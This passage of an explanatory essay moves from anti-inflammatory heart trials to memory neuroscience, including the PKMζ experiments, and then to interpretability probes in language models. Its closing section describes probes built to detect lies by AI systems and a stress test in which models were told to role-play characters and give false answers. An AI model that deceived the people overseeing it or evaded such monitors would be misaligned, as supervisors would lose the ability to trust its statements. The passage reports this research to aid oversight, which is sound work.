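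So the fall in CRP in RESCUE and ZEUS was good evidence that the antibody had reached its target, but very weak evidence that arteries had become less inflamed. The fall in free IL-6 doesn't show that either, because researchers measured it in blood. The antibody might not have neutralised the IL-6 that cells release inside plaques, or other signalling proteins could have kept the plaques inflamed.

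CRP can be a poor measure of inflammation in the arteries even without such a drug. Inflammation in a coronary artery alters the fat around it, and software can estimate the inflammation from how that fat looks on a CT scan. EMJ's *EuroPCR 2026* (2026) describes a study of 2,075 patients who had a scan before a procedure to open their coronary arteries. Those whose scans showed high inflammation had about three times the rate of death, heart attack or repeat procedures over the next three years. Patients with high inflammation on the scan but low CRP did worse than patients with high CRP alone.

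In *Lessons From ZEUS on Targeting Inflammation, With Peter Libby, MD* (2026), the cardiologist Peter Libby suggests testing whether the scan is better than CRP for selecting patients for anti-inflammatory trials. But the scan is also a marker, so its association with heart attacks could mislead researchers as CRP's did. Libby calls it speculative to use changes in the scan to predict changes in risk.

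### Whether IL-6 is the harmful route

Ziltivekimab may have reduced inflammation in the arteries without reducing the part of it that causes heart attacks. IL-1β does more than raise IL-6, so canakinumab could have worked mainly by blocking IL-1β's other effects. Paul Ridker, who led both CANTOS and ZEUS, said in a press release that a logical next step is to block the NLRP3 inflammasome, a group of proteins inside cells that activates IL-1β.

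The genetic evidence is hard to reconcile with this explanation, because variants affecting the IL-6 receptor and variants near the IL-6 gene both support a role for IL-6 in heart disease. A narrower version would be that the receptor contributes to heart disease in a way that an antibody against IL-6 can't block. Zhang and colleagues mention a form of signalling in which one immune cell presents IL-6, already bound to the receptor, to another cell. Drugs that block the receptor may prevent this, while antibodies against IL-6 may not. However, the variants that Zhang and colleagues studied act on IL-6 rather than the receptor, and they also predicted less heart disease.

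### Patients and timing

Ridker also thinks that IL-6 inhibition may work and that ZEUS may have tested it in the wrong people. Its participants were about ten years older than those in CANTOS and more often had diabetes, heart failure and kidney disease. In the placebo group, 6.8 per 100 had an event each year, compared with 4.5 in CANTOS. Libby suggests that advanced atherosclerosis may respond less to treatment.

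Kidney disease alone does not convincingly explain the failure. CANTOS included 1,875 people with reduced kidney function, and canakinumab lowered their rate of events by 18%, about as much as in everyone else, although the confidence interval only just excluded no effect. Other differences between patients could matter more. In an exploratory analysis described by the American College of Cardiology, canakinumab reduced events by 62% in people whose blood cells had acquired mutations in the TET2 gene. The confidence interval was wide, from a 4% to an 85% reduction, so the finding needs testing in a new trial before it can be used to choose patients.

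Timing is a stronger argument, because the genetic studies compared people whose IL-6 signalling had differed since before birth. Extrapolating Zhang and colleagues' result to a 64% fall in CRP would predict about 27% fewer cases of coronary disease, though they deliberately avoided extrapolating that far. ZEUS clearly excludes a benefit that large over 33 months.

Lowering LDL cholesterol over a lifetime has a larger effect than lowering it for a few years. Inherited variants that lower LDL by 1 mmol/L reduce coronary disease by roughly 55%, while statins reduce major vascular events by about 22% for the same change over several years. On a logarithmic scale, statins achieve about a third of the lifelong effect. If the same fraction held for IL-6, the expected benefit in ZEUS would have been about 9%, and the trial's confidence interval extends to a 12% reduction. The calculation is rough,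 but it means that ZEUS and the genetic studies may be compatible, because a few years of treatment need not do as much as a lifetime of lower IL-6 signalling.

### Harms and chance

Ziltivekimab caused harm. Serious infections occurred in 20.4% of the people who took it and 17.9% of those on the placebo, and 3.2% and 2.5%, respectively, died of an infection. Serious clots in the veins were also more common with ziltivekimab, at 1.6% against 0.6%. These harms could in principle have offset a benefit to the arteries, as in the surrogate paradox.

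Infections are unlikely to have hidden a benefit from ziltivekimab. If the drug had otherwise prevented 15% of events, as the middle dose of canakinumab did, about 85 fewer people would have had one. Its side effects would have had to cause roughly 80 heart attacks, strokes or cardiovascular deaths to hide that benefit. Only about 80 more people had a serious infection on ziltivekimab than expected at the placebo rate, and most infections do not lead to a heart attack. Clots are harder to rule out. If the drug made blood more likely to clot in arteries as well as veins, the main outcome would include some heart attacks caused by the drug. The investigators could not tell whether the clots in the veins were due to the drug, the type of patient or chance.

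Chance may also explain part of the contrast with CANTOS. If canakinumab and ziltivekimab were equally effective, about one in ten pairs of such trials would still produce hazard ratios as far apart as 0.85 and 0.99. Both drugs might have a small benefit that CANTOS somewhat overestimated.

### Experiments that could separate the explanations

The explanations predict different results for three experiments: scanning arteries during treatment with ziltivekimab, giving ziltivekimab to people at an earlier stage of disease, and giving patients like those in ZEUS a drug that acts earlier in the pathway.

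| Explanation | Artery inflammation on ziltivekimab | Ziltivekimab in earlier disease | IL-1β or NLRP3 drug in ZEUS-like patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRP tracked the liver, not the artery | Unchanged | No benefit | Fewer events, if the drug calms the arteries |
| IL-6 is not the harmful route | Falls | No benefit | Fewer events |
| Wrong patients or timing | Falls | Fewer events | Little benefit |
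| Harms offset a benefit | Falls | Fewer events, if the harms are rarer | Depends on that drug's own harms |

Only the scans distinguish the first two rows. TrialX's *Specifying the anti-inflammatory effects of ziltivekimab* describes a placebo-controlled trial designed to distinguish them in 40 people with coronary disease and raised CRP. The trial uses a radioactive tracer that collects in inflamed tissue to test whether 20 weeks of treatment reduces inflammation in the artery wall. Clinical Trials Finder lists a larger trial, with 332 participants, that was set up to image coronary plaques from inside the arteries over about 15 months. Neither scan observes the hidden process directly, and a tracer that responded to IL-6 itself would have the same flaw as CRP. To rule this out, researchers would need to show that the tracer signal also falls when a treatment with a different mechanism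 reduces inflammation in the artery wall.

A trial in people with early atherosclerosis and healthy kidneys would be the clearest test of timing, but such people have few heart attacks, so the trial would need many participants and many years. Results will come sooner from ARTEMIS, an ongoing trial of ziltivekimab in people recovering from a heart attack. Novo Nordisk expects them in the first half of 2027. A clear benefit would show that blocking IL-6 can prevent events in some patients, and would be strong evidence against the second row of the table. It would not show whether ZEUS failed because of its patients' kidneys, age or stage of disease, since ARTEMIS differs from it in several of these respects. If ARTEMIS fails, early treatment could still work, but the case for it would rest almost entirely on genetics, which may not be enough. Genetic studies had strongly implicated lipoprotein(a),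 a cholesterol-carrying particle, in heart disease, yet Topol reports that in 2026 a large trial of lowering it also failed to reduce heart events.

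## Blocking and imitating a marker in memory research

Heart researchers had only a few drugs to test the pathway behind CRP. Neuroscientists who study memory can change their marker in many more ways, even in chosen cells of a living animal. Their hidden process is memory storage, meaning whatever the brain keeps between learning something and recalling it. Their marker is a lasting change in the strength of synapses, the connections through which neurons signal to each other.

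Researchers measure the strength of a group of synapses by stimulating the neurons on one side and recording how strongly the neurons on the other side respond. *Dynamic learning and memory, synaptic plasticity and neurogenesis* recounts how Terje Lømo and Timothy Bliss showed in 1973 that rapid electrical stimulation strengthened synapses in the hippocampus of rabbits. The hippocampus is a brain region that animals need for remembering places. Neuroscientists call this kind of lasting increase in synaptic strength long-term potentiation, or LTP.

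### Four criteria

Martin, Grimwood and Morris (2000), in *Synaptic Plasticity and Memory*, set out four kinds of evidence that would together show that changes in synaptic strength store memories:

1. **Detection.** Learning produces a measurable change in synaptic strength.
2. **Prevention.** An animal cannot learn if something stops its synapses from changing.
3. **Erasure.** Undoing the change after learning removes the memory.
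4. **Mimicry.** Producing the same change artificially gives an animal a memory of something it never experienced.

Detecting a marker after learning shows only a correlation. Whitlock, Heynen and colleagues (2006), in *Learning Induces Long-Term Potentiation in the Hippocampus*, gave rats a single shock in a dark compartment, which was enough to make them avoid the compartment. Synaptic responses grew at a minority of the recording sites in the hippocampus. At those sites, later electrical stimulation produced less additional long-term potentiation (LTP) than usual, which suggests that learning had already used the same mechanism.

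But a change that accompanies learning may be a by-product of what the animal was doing. Earlier researchers had seen synaptic responses grow while rats explored a new place, and took this as a sign of learning. Moser, Mathiesen and Andersen (1993) found that the exercise had warmed the rats' brains, and that warming the brain without exploration had the same effect on the responses.

The evidence from preventing LTP comes largely from drugs that block NMDA receptors, the receptors that trigger its most studied form. Steele and Morris (1999) trained rats to find a platform hidden underwater in a pool. The platform moved every day, so the rats had to find it on their first swim and remember the place for the next one. Rats given an NMDA blocker did well if the second swim came 15 seconds later, but poorly after 20 minutes or two hours. They could evidently still see, swim and follow the rules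 of the task.

This shows that the receptors help to form a memory that lasts 20 minutes. But the receptors have other functions, so the result doesn't show that stronger synapses hold the memory afterwards. Bannerman and colleagues (1995) found that rats that had already learned to navigate one pool could learn a second one despite the drug. In untrained rats, the drug may therefore have disrupted something other than storing the platform's location.

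### Erasing and restoring a memory

The best-known erasure experiment uses optogenetics, in which researchers give chosen neurons a gene for a light-sensitive protein and then control them with flashes of light. Nabavi, Fox and colleagues (2014), in *Engineering a Memory with LTD and LTP*, used it on rats, in nerve fibres that carry signals about sound to the amygdala. When they paired the flashes with shocks to the feet, the rats learned to fear the flashes. The researchers then weakened the synapses with one flash per second, and the fear response disappeared. Flashes at 100 per second strengthened the synapses again and brought the response back.

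The recovery makes permanent damage an unlikely explanation for the loss. However, Abraham, Jones and Glanzman (2019), in *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?*, point out that the memory may have been stored elsewhere, and the weakened fibres might have sent too weak a signal to retrieve it. The experiment would then have blocked and restored access to the memory while the memory itself remained intact.

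Abraham and colleagues also describe a later experiment on two fear memories in overlapping groups of amygdala cells. Weakening one memory's synapses left the other memory intact. The manipulation was therefore very specific, but each memory's synapses could still have been a route to information stored elsewhere.

### Reactivating cells and creating memories

Researchers can also mark the neurons that are active while an animal learns. Active neurons switch on certain genes, such as *Fos*. Researchers attach the gene for a light-sensitive protein to the DNA that switches on *Fos*, and use a drug to limit the protein's production to a chosen period. Light can later reactivate the cells that were active in that period.

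In *Optogenetic Stimulation of a Hippocampal Engram Activates Fear Memory Recall*, Liu, Ramirez and colleagues (2012) tagged hippocampal cells while mice received shocks in one box. They then put the mice in a different box and used light to activate the tagged cells. The mice froze, a sign of fear. Mice whose cells had been tagged in a box without shocks did not freeze.

The tags can last for weeks. *A Synaptic Framework for the Persistence of Memory Engrams* (Rao-Ruiz, Visser and colleagues, 2021) describes studies in which cells in the prefrontal cortex that were active during fear learning were necessary for the memory a month later, but not in the first days. Researchers who tested these cells only soon after learning would have wrongly concluded that the memory did not depend on them at any stage.

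The same group created a false memory the following year. They tagged the cells that were active while mice explored a harmless box, then reactivated those cells while shocking the mice in a second box. When the mice returned to the first box, they froze, although they had never been shocked there.

Those mice had visited the harmless box, but *Memory Formation in the Absence of Experience* (Vetere, Tran and colleagues, 2019) reports a memory created by stimulation alone. The researchers activated cells that normally respond to a particular smell while also stimulating a pathway that signals something unpleasant. The mice later avoided the real smell, although they had never encountered it before. When the researchers stimulated a reward pathway instead, the mice preferred the smell.

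These experiments show that activating the right cells is enough to produce or recall a memory. They come close to mimicry but don't achieve it, because the stimulation imitated an experience, which the brain then learned from through its own processes. To meet the fourth criterion, researchers would have to set the synapses directly to the strengths that learning would have given them. *Synaptic plasticity through a naturalistic lens* (Piette, Gervasi and Venance, 2023) describes moving from groups of cells to synapses as the next challenge.

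One tagging experiment suggests that a memory can survive without the marker. In *Engram Cells Retain Memory Under Retrograde Amnesia*, Ryan, Roy and colleagues (2015) gave mice a drug that stops cells from making proteins, immediately after the mice learned to fear a box. The tagged cells did not develop the usual stronger synapses. The mice did not freeze when they returned to the box, but they did freeze when light reactivated the tagged cells. The researchers concluded that the pattern of connections between cells stores the memory, while stronger synapses are needed to retrieve it. However, the tag itself may have preserved some of the information, since it recorded which cells to activate.

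### An inhibitor that erased memories

Research on the enzyme PKMζ (protein kinase M-zeta) shows how hard it can be to block only one thing. Synapses make more PKMζ when they undergo LTP. Most related enzymes contain a section that keeps them switched off until a signal arrives. PKMζ lacks that section, so it stays active, which made it a promising candidate for keeping synapses strong. In 2006 a team including Todd Sacktor and André Fenton reported that ZIP, a small protein fragment that imitates the missing section and blocks the enzyme, erased a day-old memory in rats.

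*PKMζ Maintains Spatial, Instrumental, and Classically Conditioned Long-Term Memories* (Serrano, Friedman and colleagues, 2008) extended the finding to other tasks. In one, rats spent six days learning which arms of an eight-armed maze held food. The next day, two hours before a test, the researchers injected ZIP into the hippocampus of eight rats, salt water into nine, and a scrambled version of ZIP into nine more. The ZIP rats did no better than untrained ones, while the other two groups performed as well as before. Two weeks later, after ZIP should have worn off, the ZIP rats still chose correctly only 59% of the time, compared with 97% for the rats given salt water.

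The controls were good. ZIP did not make rats return more often to an arm they had already visited, so their short-term memory still worked. A chemically unrelated inhibitor, chelerythrine, also erased a memory, and rats given it could quickly start learning again. In another laboratory test, Madroñal, Gruart and colleagues (2010) trained animals to blink at a signal and found that ZIP reversed both the synaptic strengthening and the learned response (*PKMζ Inhibition Reverses Learning-Induced Increases in Hippocampal Synaptic Strength and Memory*).

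### Mice without the enzyme

Two laboratories studied mice that lacked the gene for PKMζ. Volk, Bachman and colleagues (2013), in *PKM-ζ is not required for hippocampal synaptic plasticity, learning and memory*, found normal LTP and no deficits in several memory tasks. Lee, Kanter and colleagues (2013), in *Prkcz null mice show normal learning and memory*, also found normal memory. Worse for the hypothesis, ZIP still reversed LTP in the first laboratory's mice, and in the second laboratory's mice it still weakened a memory of where they had received cocaine.

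ZIP must therefore have another target, since it cannot block an enzyme that is absent. Lee and colleagues also found that ZIP and its scrambled version inhibited PKMζ about equally well in a test tube. Yet the scrambled version had not erased memories in rats. If the two also inhibit PKMζ equally well in the brain, then blocking PKMζ cannot explain why ZIP erased memories.

ZIP may also have less specific effects. *aPKC in neuronal differentiation, maturation and function* mentions one study in which ZIP suppressed neural activity about as much as the anaesthetic lidocaine, and another in which both versions could kill neurons grown in a dish. Sacktor's laboratory disputes that such effects explain the erasure, because the usual dose did not affect ordinary synapses in its experiments.

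The normal memory of the mutant mice was weaker evidence against PKMζ, because another enzyme could have taken over its function. Fenton and Sacktor immediately suggested this, according to Alzforum's *Memory Molecule to Relinquish Star Status?*. The obvious candidate was PKCι/λ, a close relative of PKMζ that ZIP also blocks, but both laboratories had looked for extra PKCι/λ in their mice and found none. Volk and colleagues had also deleted the PKMζ gene in adult mice, which left less time for a substitute to develop, and LTP was still normal.

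### Testing each drug where its target is missing

Tsokas, Hsieh and colleagues (2016), in *Compensation for PKMζ in long-term potentiation and spatial long-term memory*, found the extra PKCι/λ by measuring only the upper part of the hippocampus. They saw no increase when they measured half a brain at once, which may explain why others had missed it.

They then tested two more selective treatments on mice trained to avoid part of a rotating platform. The first, injected before each training session, was an antisense strand, a short piece of genetic material that stops cells from making new PKMζ. The second, injected a day after training, was ICAP, a drug that blocks PKCι/λ but not PKMζ.

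| Treatment | Memory in normal mice | Memory in mice without PKMζ |
|---|---|---|
| Antisense against PKMζ | Impaired | Intact |
| ICAP, which blocks PKCι/λ | Intact | Impaired |

This is a much better test than giving ZIP to normal mice. The antisense strand has nothing to bind to in mice without PKMζ, so if it impaired memory through an unrelated side effect, it should have impaired memory in those mice too. The pattern also suggests that the two kinds of mice store memories with different enzymes. However, the difference between the antisense strand's effects in the two kinds of mice only just reached significance (p = 0.049), and little is known about whether ICAP blocks other enzymes.

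If PKCι/λ substitutes for PKMζ, deleting both enzymes should impair memory even though deleting either one does not. Tsokas, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PKMζ-PKCι/λ double-knockout demonstrates atypical PKC is crucial*. They first showed that deleting the PKMζ gene in adult mice triggers compensation. A week after training, PKMζ in part of the hippocampus was at about 25% of its normal level, while PKCι/λ was at about 400%.

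They then took mice born without PKMζ and also deleted the PKCι/λ gene in the hippocampus. LTP faded within one to two hours in tissue without either enzyme, but lasted at least the three hours of the recording in tissue that still had PKCι/λ. Eight mice lacking both enzymes learned to avoid the shocks in their first session just as well as eight mice lacking only PKMζ, but the mice lacking both did not remember the next day.

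The mice's short-term memory was intact, so the deletion probably didn't just make them ill or unable to do the task. But the researchers deleted the second gene three weeks before training, so the experiment can't distinguish between forming and maintaining a long-term memory. The ICAP result is better evidence for maintenance, because the mice received ICAP after they had learned.

A blocking drug and a gene deletion can therefore mislead in opposite directions. The drug can abolish a memory by acting on the wrong molecule, and giving it to animals that lack its target helps to detect this error. After a gene deletion, the memory can survive because another molecule takes over, which removing the likely substitute helps to detect.

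### The revised hypothesis

Even if PKMζ maintains memories, each molecule lasts a few days at most. *Coupled feedback loops maintain synaptic long-term potentiation* (Helfer and Shultz, 2018) showed with a computer model that a synapse could stay strong if PKMζ promoted its own production and helped keep receptors at the synapse, and if those receptors kept PKMζ there.

A newer version of the hypothesis adds a protein called KIBRA, which holds PKMζ at strengthened synapses. *The molecular bond that helps secure your memories* (Quanta Magazine, 2025) explains that their bond persists as new molecules replace old ones. Hsieh, Cano and colleagues tested this in *PKMζ-KIBRA interactions, molecular turnover, and memory* (2026) by injecting five mice with ζ-stat, a drug that interferes with the bond, four weeks after training. Two days later, when the drug had left the brain, these mice did not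 remember which area to avoid, while five untreated mice did.

In earlier experiments, ζ-stat did not affect memory in mice without PKMζ, which Hsieh and colleagues take as evidence against side effects. This evidence is good but not conclusive, because those mice store memories with a different enzyme. A side effect that disrupts some other part of the normal mechanism might not affect them either. The paper's more specific claim, that KIBRA and PKMζ form clusters of at least three pairs, is based on structures predicted by the AI system AlphaFold 3 and on a mathematical model. Nobody has yet observed these clusters in a synapse.

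Under the revised hypothesis, which is more modest than the original, PKMζ may maintain memories in normal mice, but only together with KIBRA, and a related enzyme can replace PKMζ. Most of the evidence still comes from Sacktor's laboratory and its collaborators, so it would be particularly valuable for an independent group to repeat the double deletion.

### Components, causes and by-products

If blocking PKMζ does erase memories, the enzyme could be part of the storage, or it could support the storage from outside, as a power supply supports a computer's memory. Cutting the power erases the data even though the power supply doesn't store them.

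In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), the philosopher Carl Craver proposed a way to identify components, which he called mutual manipulability. Something is a component of a process if three conditions hold:

1. **It is part of the system that carries out the process.** Synapses are part of the brain. The adrenal glands are not, although their hormones affect memory.
2. **Some intervention on the part changes the process.** Weakening the right synapses should impair the memory.
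3. **Some intervention on the process changes the part.** Giving an animal a new memory should change some of its synapses.

A by-product fails the second condition, and a cause outside the process normally fails the third. For example, a grill's flame cooks meat, but cooking meat in an oven doesn't light the grill. The criteria of Martin and colleagues fit this scheme. Detection tests whether changing memory changes synapses, while the other three test whether changing synapses changes memory.

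Blood flow rises in brain regions that are active during remembering, and stopping it abolishes memory, yet few people would say that blood stores memories. Craver responds that interfering with such a background condition has crude and widespread effects. Cutting off the blood supply disrupts everything a brain region does, whereas changing a true component can alter one memory without affecting others.

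### Changing a whole without changing its parts

Baumgartner and Gebharter (2016), in *Constitutive Relevance, Mutual Manipulability, and Fat-Handedness*, object to the third condition. A process consists of its parts, so it cannot change unless at least one of them changes. Training an animal changes its memory by changing the synapses that make up the memory, so the change in the synapses is not a later effect of the change in the memory.

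The training therefore affects the synapses by a route that bypasses the memory, which violates Woodward's conditions. Every intervention on the memory that changes a synapse is fat-handed in this way, so nobody could satisfy Craver's third condition in its strict form.

One response is to relax the definition of an intervention so that it ignores changes that follow from the relation between a whole and its parts. But then things that only influence memory storage can also pass the test. Training also releases noradrenaline in the amygdala, and blocking noradrenaline weakens the resulting memory. Noradrenaline passes the relaxed test because it is in the brain, changes when memory changes, and affects memory when researchers manipulate it. Yet most neuroscientists think it influences how well a memory is stored but doesn't store the memory itself. The experiments fit that view just as well,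 because training could affect noradrenaline and memory by separate routes.

Baumgartner and Casini (2017), in *An Abductive Theory of Constitution*, base a method on this objection. If a memory and a synaptic change were separate effects of training, researchers should eventually find a way to change the memory without changing the synapses. If they try many ways and always fail, the best explanation is that the synaptic change is part of the memory. This conclusion is provisional, since the next attempt might succeed. Ryan and colleagues may have separated the two in their amnesic mice, if the memory that light could recall existed without stronger synapses.

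Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021), in *Constitutive Relevance and Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, give up the idea of intervening on a whole process. They define a component as a part that lies causally between the process's input and its output:

training → synaptic change → freezing

Researchers can then use two experiments. In the first, they provide the input and check whether the part changes. In the second, they change the part and check whether the output changes, which rules out by-products because those do not affect the output. The change imposed in the second experiment must resemble the one observed in the first, so flooding a brain region with an enzyme is less informative than reproducing the increase that learning causes.

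Whether a molecule counts as a component of the process depends on where the process is said to begin and end. Noradrenaline is on the causal path from training to freezing, so it counts if the process runs from one to the other. If storage begins only after training, noradrenaline released during training is an earlier cause rather than a component. PKMζ would still count on the evidence from Sacktor's laboratory, because it stays elevated for at least a month and blocking its bond with KIBRA during that time impairs memory. But freezing and avoidance depend on recall as well as storage, so being on the path from training to behaviour doesn't show that a molecule belongs to storage in particular.

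### The debate over reductionism

Researchers who experiment on PKMζ aim to explain memory in terms of molecules. *Reductionism in Engram Neuroscience* (Mace, O'Sullivan and Wilson, 2026) distinguishes two versions of this approach. Methodological reductionism holds that intervening on cells and molecules is a good way to discover causes. Explanatory reductionism holds that cells and molecules alone will provide the complete explanation. The philosopher John Bickle is a prominent defender of explaining behaviour at the cellular and molecular level.

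Mace and colleagues defend the method but consider the explanatory claim premature and probably wrong. They argue that a neuron can belong to several groups, so a list of neurons doesn't show which group is active. They also note that molecular experiments depended on earlier research at larger scales. Without psychologists' work on kinds of memory and studies of what the hippocampus does, researchers wouldn't have known where to inject a drug or which behaviour to test.

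They propose thinking of an engram, the physical basis of a memory, as a "multiply realisable causal motif" rather than one stable object. Such a motif is a pattern of causes and effects that different physical parts can carry out. The mice without PKMζ fit this description well, since they seem to store memories by the same general means with a different enzyme.

A reductionist could answer that molecular experiments revealed the substitution, and that molecules also explain its limits. PKCι/λ also binds to KIBRA, though more weakly, so it can presumably take PKMζ's place when PKMζ is absent. But it can't do so in the prefrontal cortex, where deleting PKMζ alone eliminates LTP. Tsokas and colleagues suggest that PKCι/λ may not become active there the way it does in the hippocampus. A theory of the general pattern would not have predicted this difference without information about which enzymes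 each region can use.

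## Reading internal signals in neural networks

Neuroscientists can record from only a small sample of an animal's synapses, but researchers who study an artificial neural network can record every number it computes and rerun the same input as often as they like. More recording does not settle, however, whether a pattern in those numbers amounts to a belief, an intention or an emotion.

### Activations and linear probes

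A language model is a neural network that predicts text. It splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. The list passes through a series of layers. Each layer reads the list and adds to it instead of overwriting it (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*). After the last layer, the model turns the list into a score for every token that could come next.

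Activations are the numbers that a network computes at a given layer while it processes an input. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict some property from them. Sawant and Krejčí compare it to a thermometer inserted into the network, since it takes a reading without changing the model. A linear probe multiplies each activation h by a weight w, adds up the results and adds a constant b:

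score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

In an invented example, a layer has two activations (real models have thousands), and the probe should distinguish true statements from false ones. Training produced weights of 1 and −1 and a constant of −1. The probe classifies a statement as true if its score is above zero.

| Statement | h₁ | h₂ | Score = h₁ − h₂ − 1 | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 3 | 1 | 1 | True |
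| Madrid is in Spain | 5 | 2 | 2 | True |
| Paris is in Spain | 3 | 4 | −2 | False |
| Madrid is in France | 2 | 2 | −1 | False |

Neither activation alone can distinguish true statements from false ones, because h₁ is 3 for one of each and h₂ is 2 for one of each. The difference between h₁ and h₂ separates the true statements from the false ones for all four. Probes of this kind can recover quite detailed information, such as the subject, verb and object of a sentence, which they identified with high accuracy in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026).

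The truth probe can work on new statements without having found the model's beliefs, because its training labels recorded which statements are true, not which ones the model believes. We would also expect a belief to stay the same when a statement is reworded, to affect answers to related questions, and to change with new evidence. A high score on a list of statements doesn't show that what the probe detects has any of these properties.

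### What a probe's accuracy shows

A probe can succeed for several reasons, and each predicts something different in a further test.

| Why the property is decodable | What a further test should find |
|---|---|
| The network uses it | Removing it changes the relevant behaviour |
| The network contains it but does not use it | Removing it makes no difference |
| It correlates with something else in the network | The probe fails on data where the two come apart |
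| The probe learned it from the training examples | The probe does almost as well with arbitrary labels |

Activations carry so much information about the input that a probe can learn a property by itself. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that a sufficiently flexible probe can recover anything computable from the input. For example, such a probe could learn which words are nouns even if the network treated nouns and verbs alike.

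*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes a check for this that John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed in 2019. They gave each word a random label that stayed the same in every sentence, so a probe could predict the labels only by memorising them. They called this a control task, and measured a probe's selectivity by comparing its accuracy on the real property with its accuracy on the control. Suppose one probe identifies parts of speech with 97% accuracy and the random labels with 92%, while another gets 95% and 65%. The second probe is better evidence that the network represents parts of speech, although it identifies them slightly less accurately.

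Random labels do not reveal every shortcut. If the true statements in a dataset happen to be shorter than the false ones, a probe can succeed by detecting length. Researchers therefore also train a classifier on the text alone and measure how much the activations add. *Before the Choice* (2026) treats this comparison as a necessary part of defining what a probe measures. *Excess Separability*, which concerns whether a model saw test questions during training, requires both random labels and the strongest possible classifier based on superficial differences between the two sets of questions.

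A probe that passes these checks still shows only that the information is present. *Before the Choice* cites a 2021 study by Ravichander and colleagues in which probes accurately decoded properties that the model did not need for its task. A probe's failure is also only weak evidence that the information is absent, because the network may hold it at another layer or in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

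### Removing what the probe found

In 2021, Yanai Elazar and colleagues tested whether a model uses a property that a probe can detect, with a method called amnesic probing. As *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) explains, they used a probe to find the direction that encodes the property, removed that direction from the activations, and measured how much the model's performance changed.

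In the invented example, the direction is (1, −1). Removing it replaces each statement's two activations with their average. "Madrid is in Spain", at (5, 2), and "Paris is in Spain", at (3, 4), both become (3.5, 3.5). The two statements about France both become (2, 2). Later layers can no longer distinguish true from false, so if the model's answers stay the same, it was not using this information at this layer.

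Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, summarise Elazar and colleagues' main finding that how well a probe can decode a property need not correspond to how much the property matters for the task. They also cite later work on two requirements for tests that remove a property. The removal must be complete, or the model may use a remaining copy, much as mice without PKMζ seem to rely on a related enzyme. It must also be selective, because damaging unrelated information would make it fat-handed.

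In models that describe images, information can be present but apparently unused. In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) studied LLaVA-Next, which processes an image as a series of tokens placed alongside the text. Linear probes could identify what the image showed from the image tokens' activations throughout the model. Setting all those activations to zero in the early layers ruined the model's descriptions, but doing so at a layer after the twelfth left them coherent. By the middle of the model, the image information needed for the description had apparently already reached the text tokens.

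The coherence of a model's description is a limited measure, because a fluent description can be wrong. But adding a vector to the image tokens to make the model describe a different object also worked less well in later layers, which supports the same conclusion.

Tiwari and colleagues examined a truth probe in more detail. They instructed Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, to judge statements incorrectly. They split its activations into 16,384 features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few components from a large dictionary. They then ranked the features by how closely each one aligned with the probe's direction, and separately by how sensitive the model's "True" or "False" answer was to each feature. Only two features appeared in the top 16 of both rankings.

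Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed the answer for 13% of statements, and removing 54 changed it for 27%. Removing features that mattered only to the probe changed it for 6%, and removing random features changed it for 1%. The researchers had chosen the shared features partly because the answer was sensitive to them, so their larger effect is unsurprising. The difference was also smaller (12% against 8.5%) when they chose the features on half of the data and tested them on the other half. The more useful result is that most of the probe's own features had little effect on the answer, so a developer who used the probe's largest weights to find the features behind the model's decisions would mostly pick the wrong ones.

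The changes also went mostly in one direction. In one set of 800 statements, 86 answers went from "True" to "False" and only 4 went the other way. Removing the features changed the model's answers but did not make it more truthful.

### A readable signal that did not control choices

In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) tested a signal for whether a gain or loss is settled or only on paper. In several studies, people who had lost money took more risks while the loss was on paper and fewer once they had settled it, which economists call the realization effect. Walsh and Barkett gave language models scenarios with gains or losses of both kinds and asked for a wager of 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk preference from 1 to 5. The 25 models responded to the framing, but not as people do. For example, larger settled losses tended to raise the wager instead of lowering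 it.

The internal measurements were made on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model. The probe is a direction in the model's activations at layer 18, computed from 756 pairs of prompts that differed in whether an outcome was settled or still open. The direction is the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of prompt, and the probe measures how far along it a prompt's activations lie. The settled version lay further along than the open one in 91.1% of 756 new pairs and 92.9% of 28 pairs that a different language model had written, but only 80.6% of 324 pairs that asked for a wager or an investment.

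They then tested control by steering, which means adding a chosen vector to the activations (see "Changing internal signals in neural networks"). They added the direction at four strengths and subtracted it at one, using the same 648 prompts each time. The median change in both the wager and the risk preference was zero at every setting. The mean wager rose by 7 to 15 francs when they added the direction, but also by 12 when they subtracted it.

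Ordinary correlations would have been misleading. Wagers were 84 francs higher for prompts that lay one standard deviation further along the direction. Adjusting for the topic, the amount of money and other features of the prompts reduced the difference to 5 francs, which could easily have been chance.

Walsh and Barkett think the most plausible explanation is that the signal records the status of the outcome but does not affect the choice of a number. They reject the idea that steering was too weak, arguing that subtracting the direction should then at least have reversed the effect. That argument is unconvincing, because steering that is too weak would have no effect whether the direction is added or subtracted.

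A better check was to ask the model directly whether each outcome was settled or on paper. Steering had a small effect on the answers. Adding a similar direction raised the share of "settled" answers from 14.0% to 19.8%, and subtracting it lowered the share to 12.0%. Without steering, the model was right only 52% of the time, even though its activations separated the two kinds of prompt far better. Some of these prompts contained the instruction twice, so the exact figures are uncertain, but they suggest that the model made little use of the information even when the question required it.

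The experiment covered one layer of one small model and changed the activations only at the last token. It is good evidence against assuming that a readable signal controls behaviour, but the signal might still affect something other than wagers.

### Probes for lies

A probe that could detect lies would help anyone supervising an AI system, and researchers have built many probes for this purpose. Most of them define a lie as a statement that the model believes to be false. They can check whether a statement is false, but they cannot observe whether the model believes it to be false.

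von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight earlier probes, one of them in two versions. They told three language models to play characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, asked factual questions, and collected the false answers. They also collected the true answers that the same models gave as ordinary assistants. This produced 8,916 responses.

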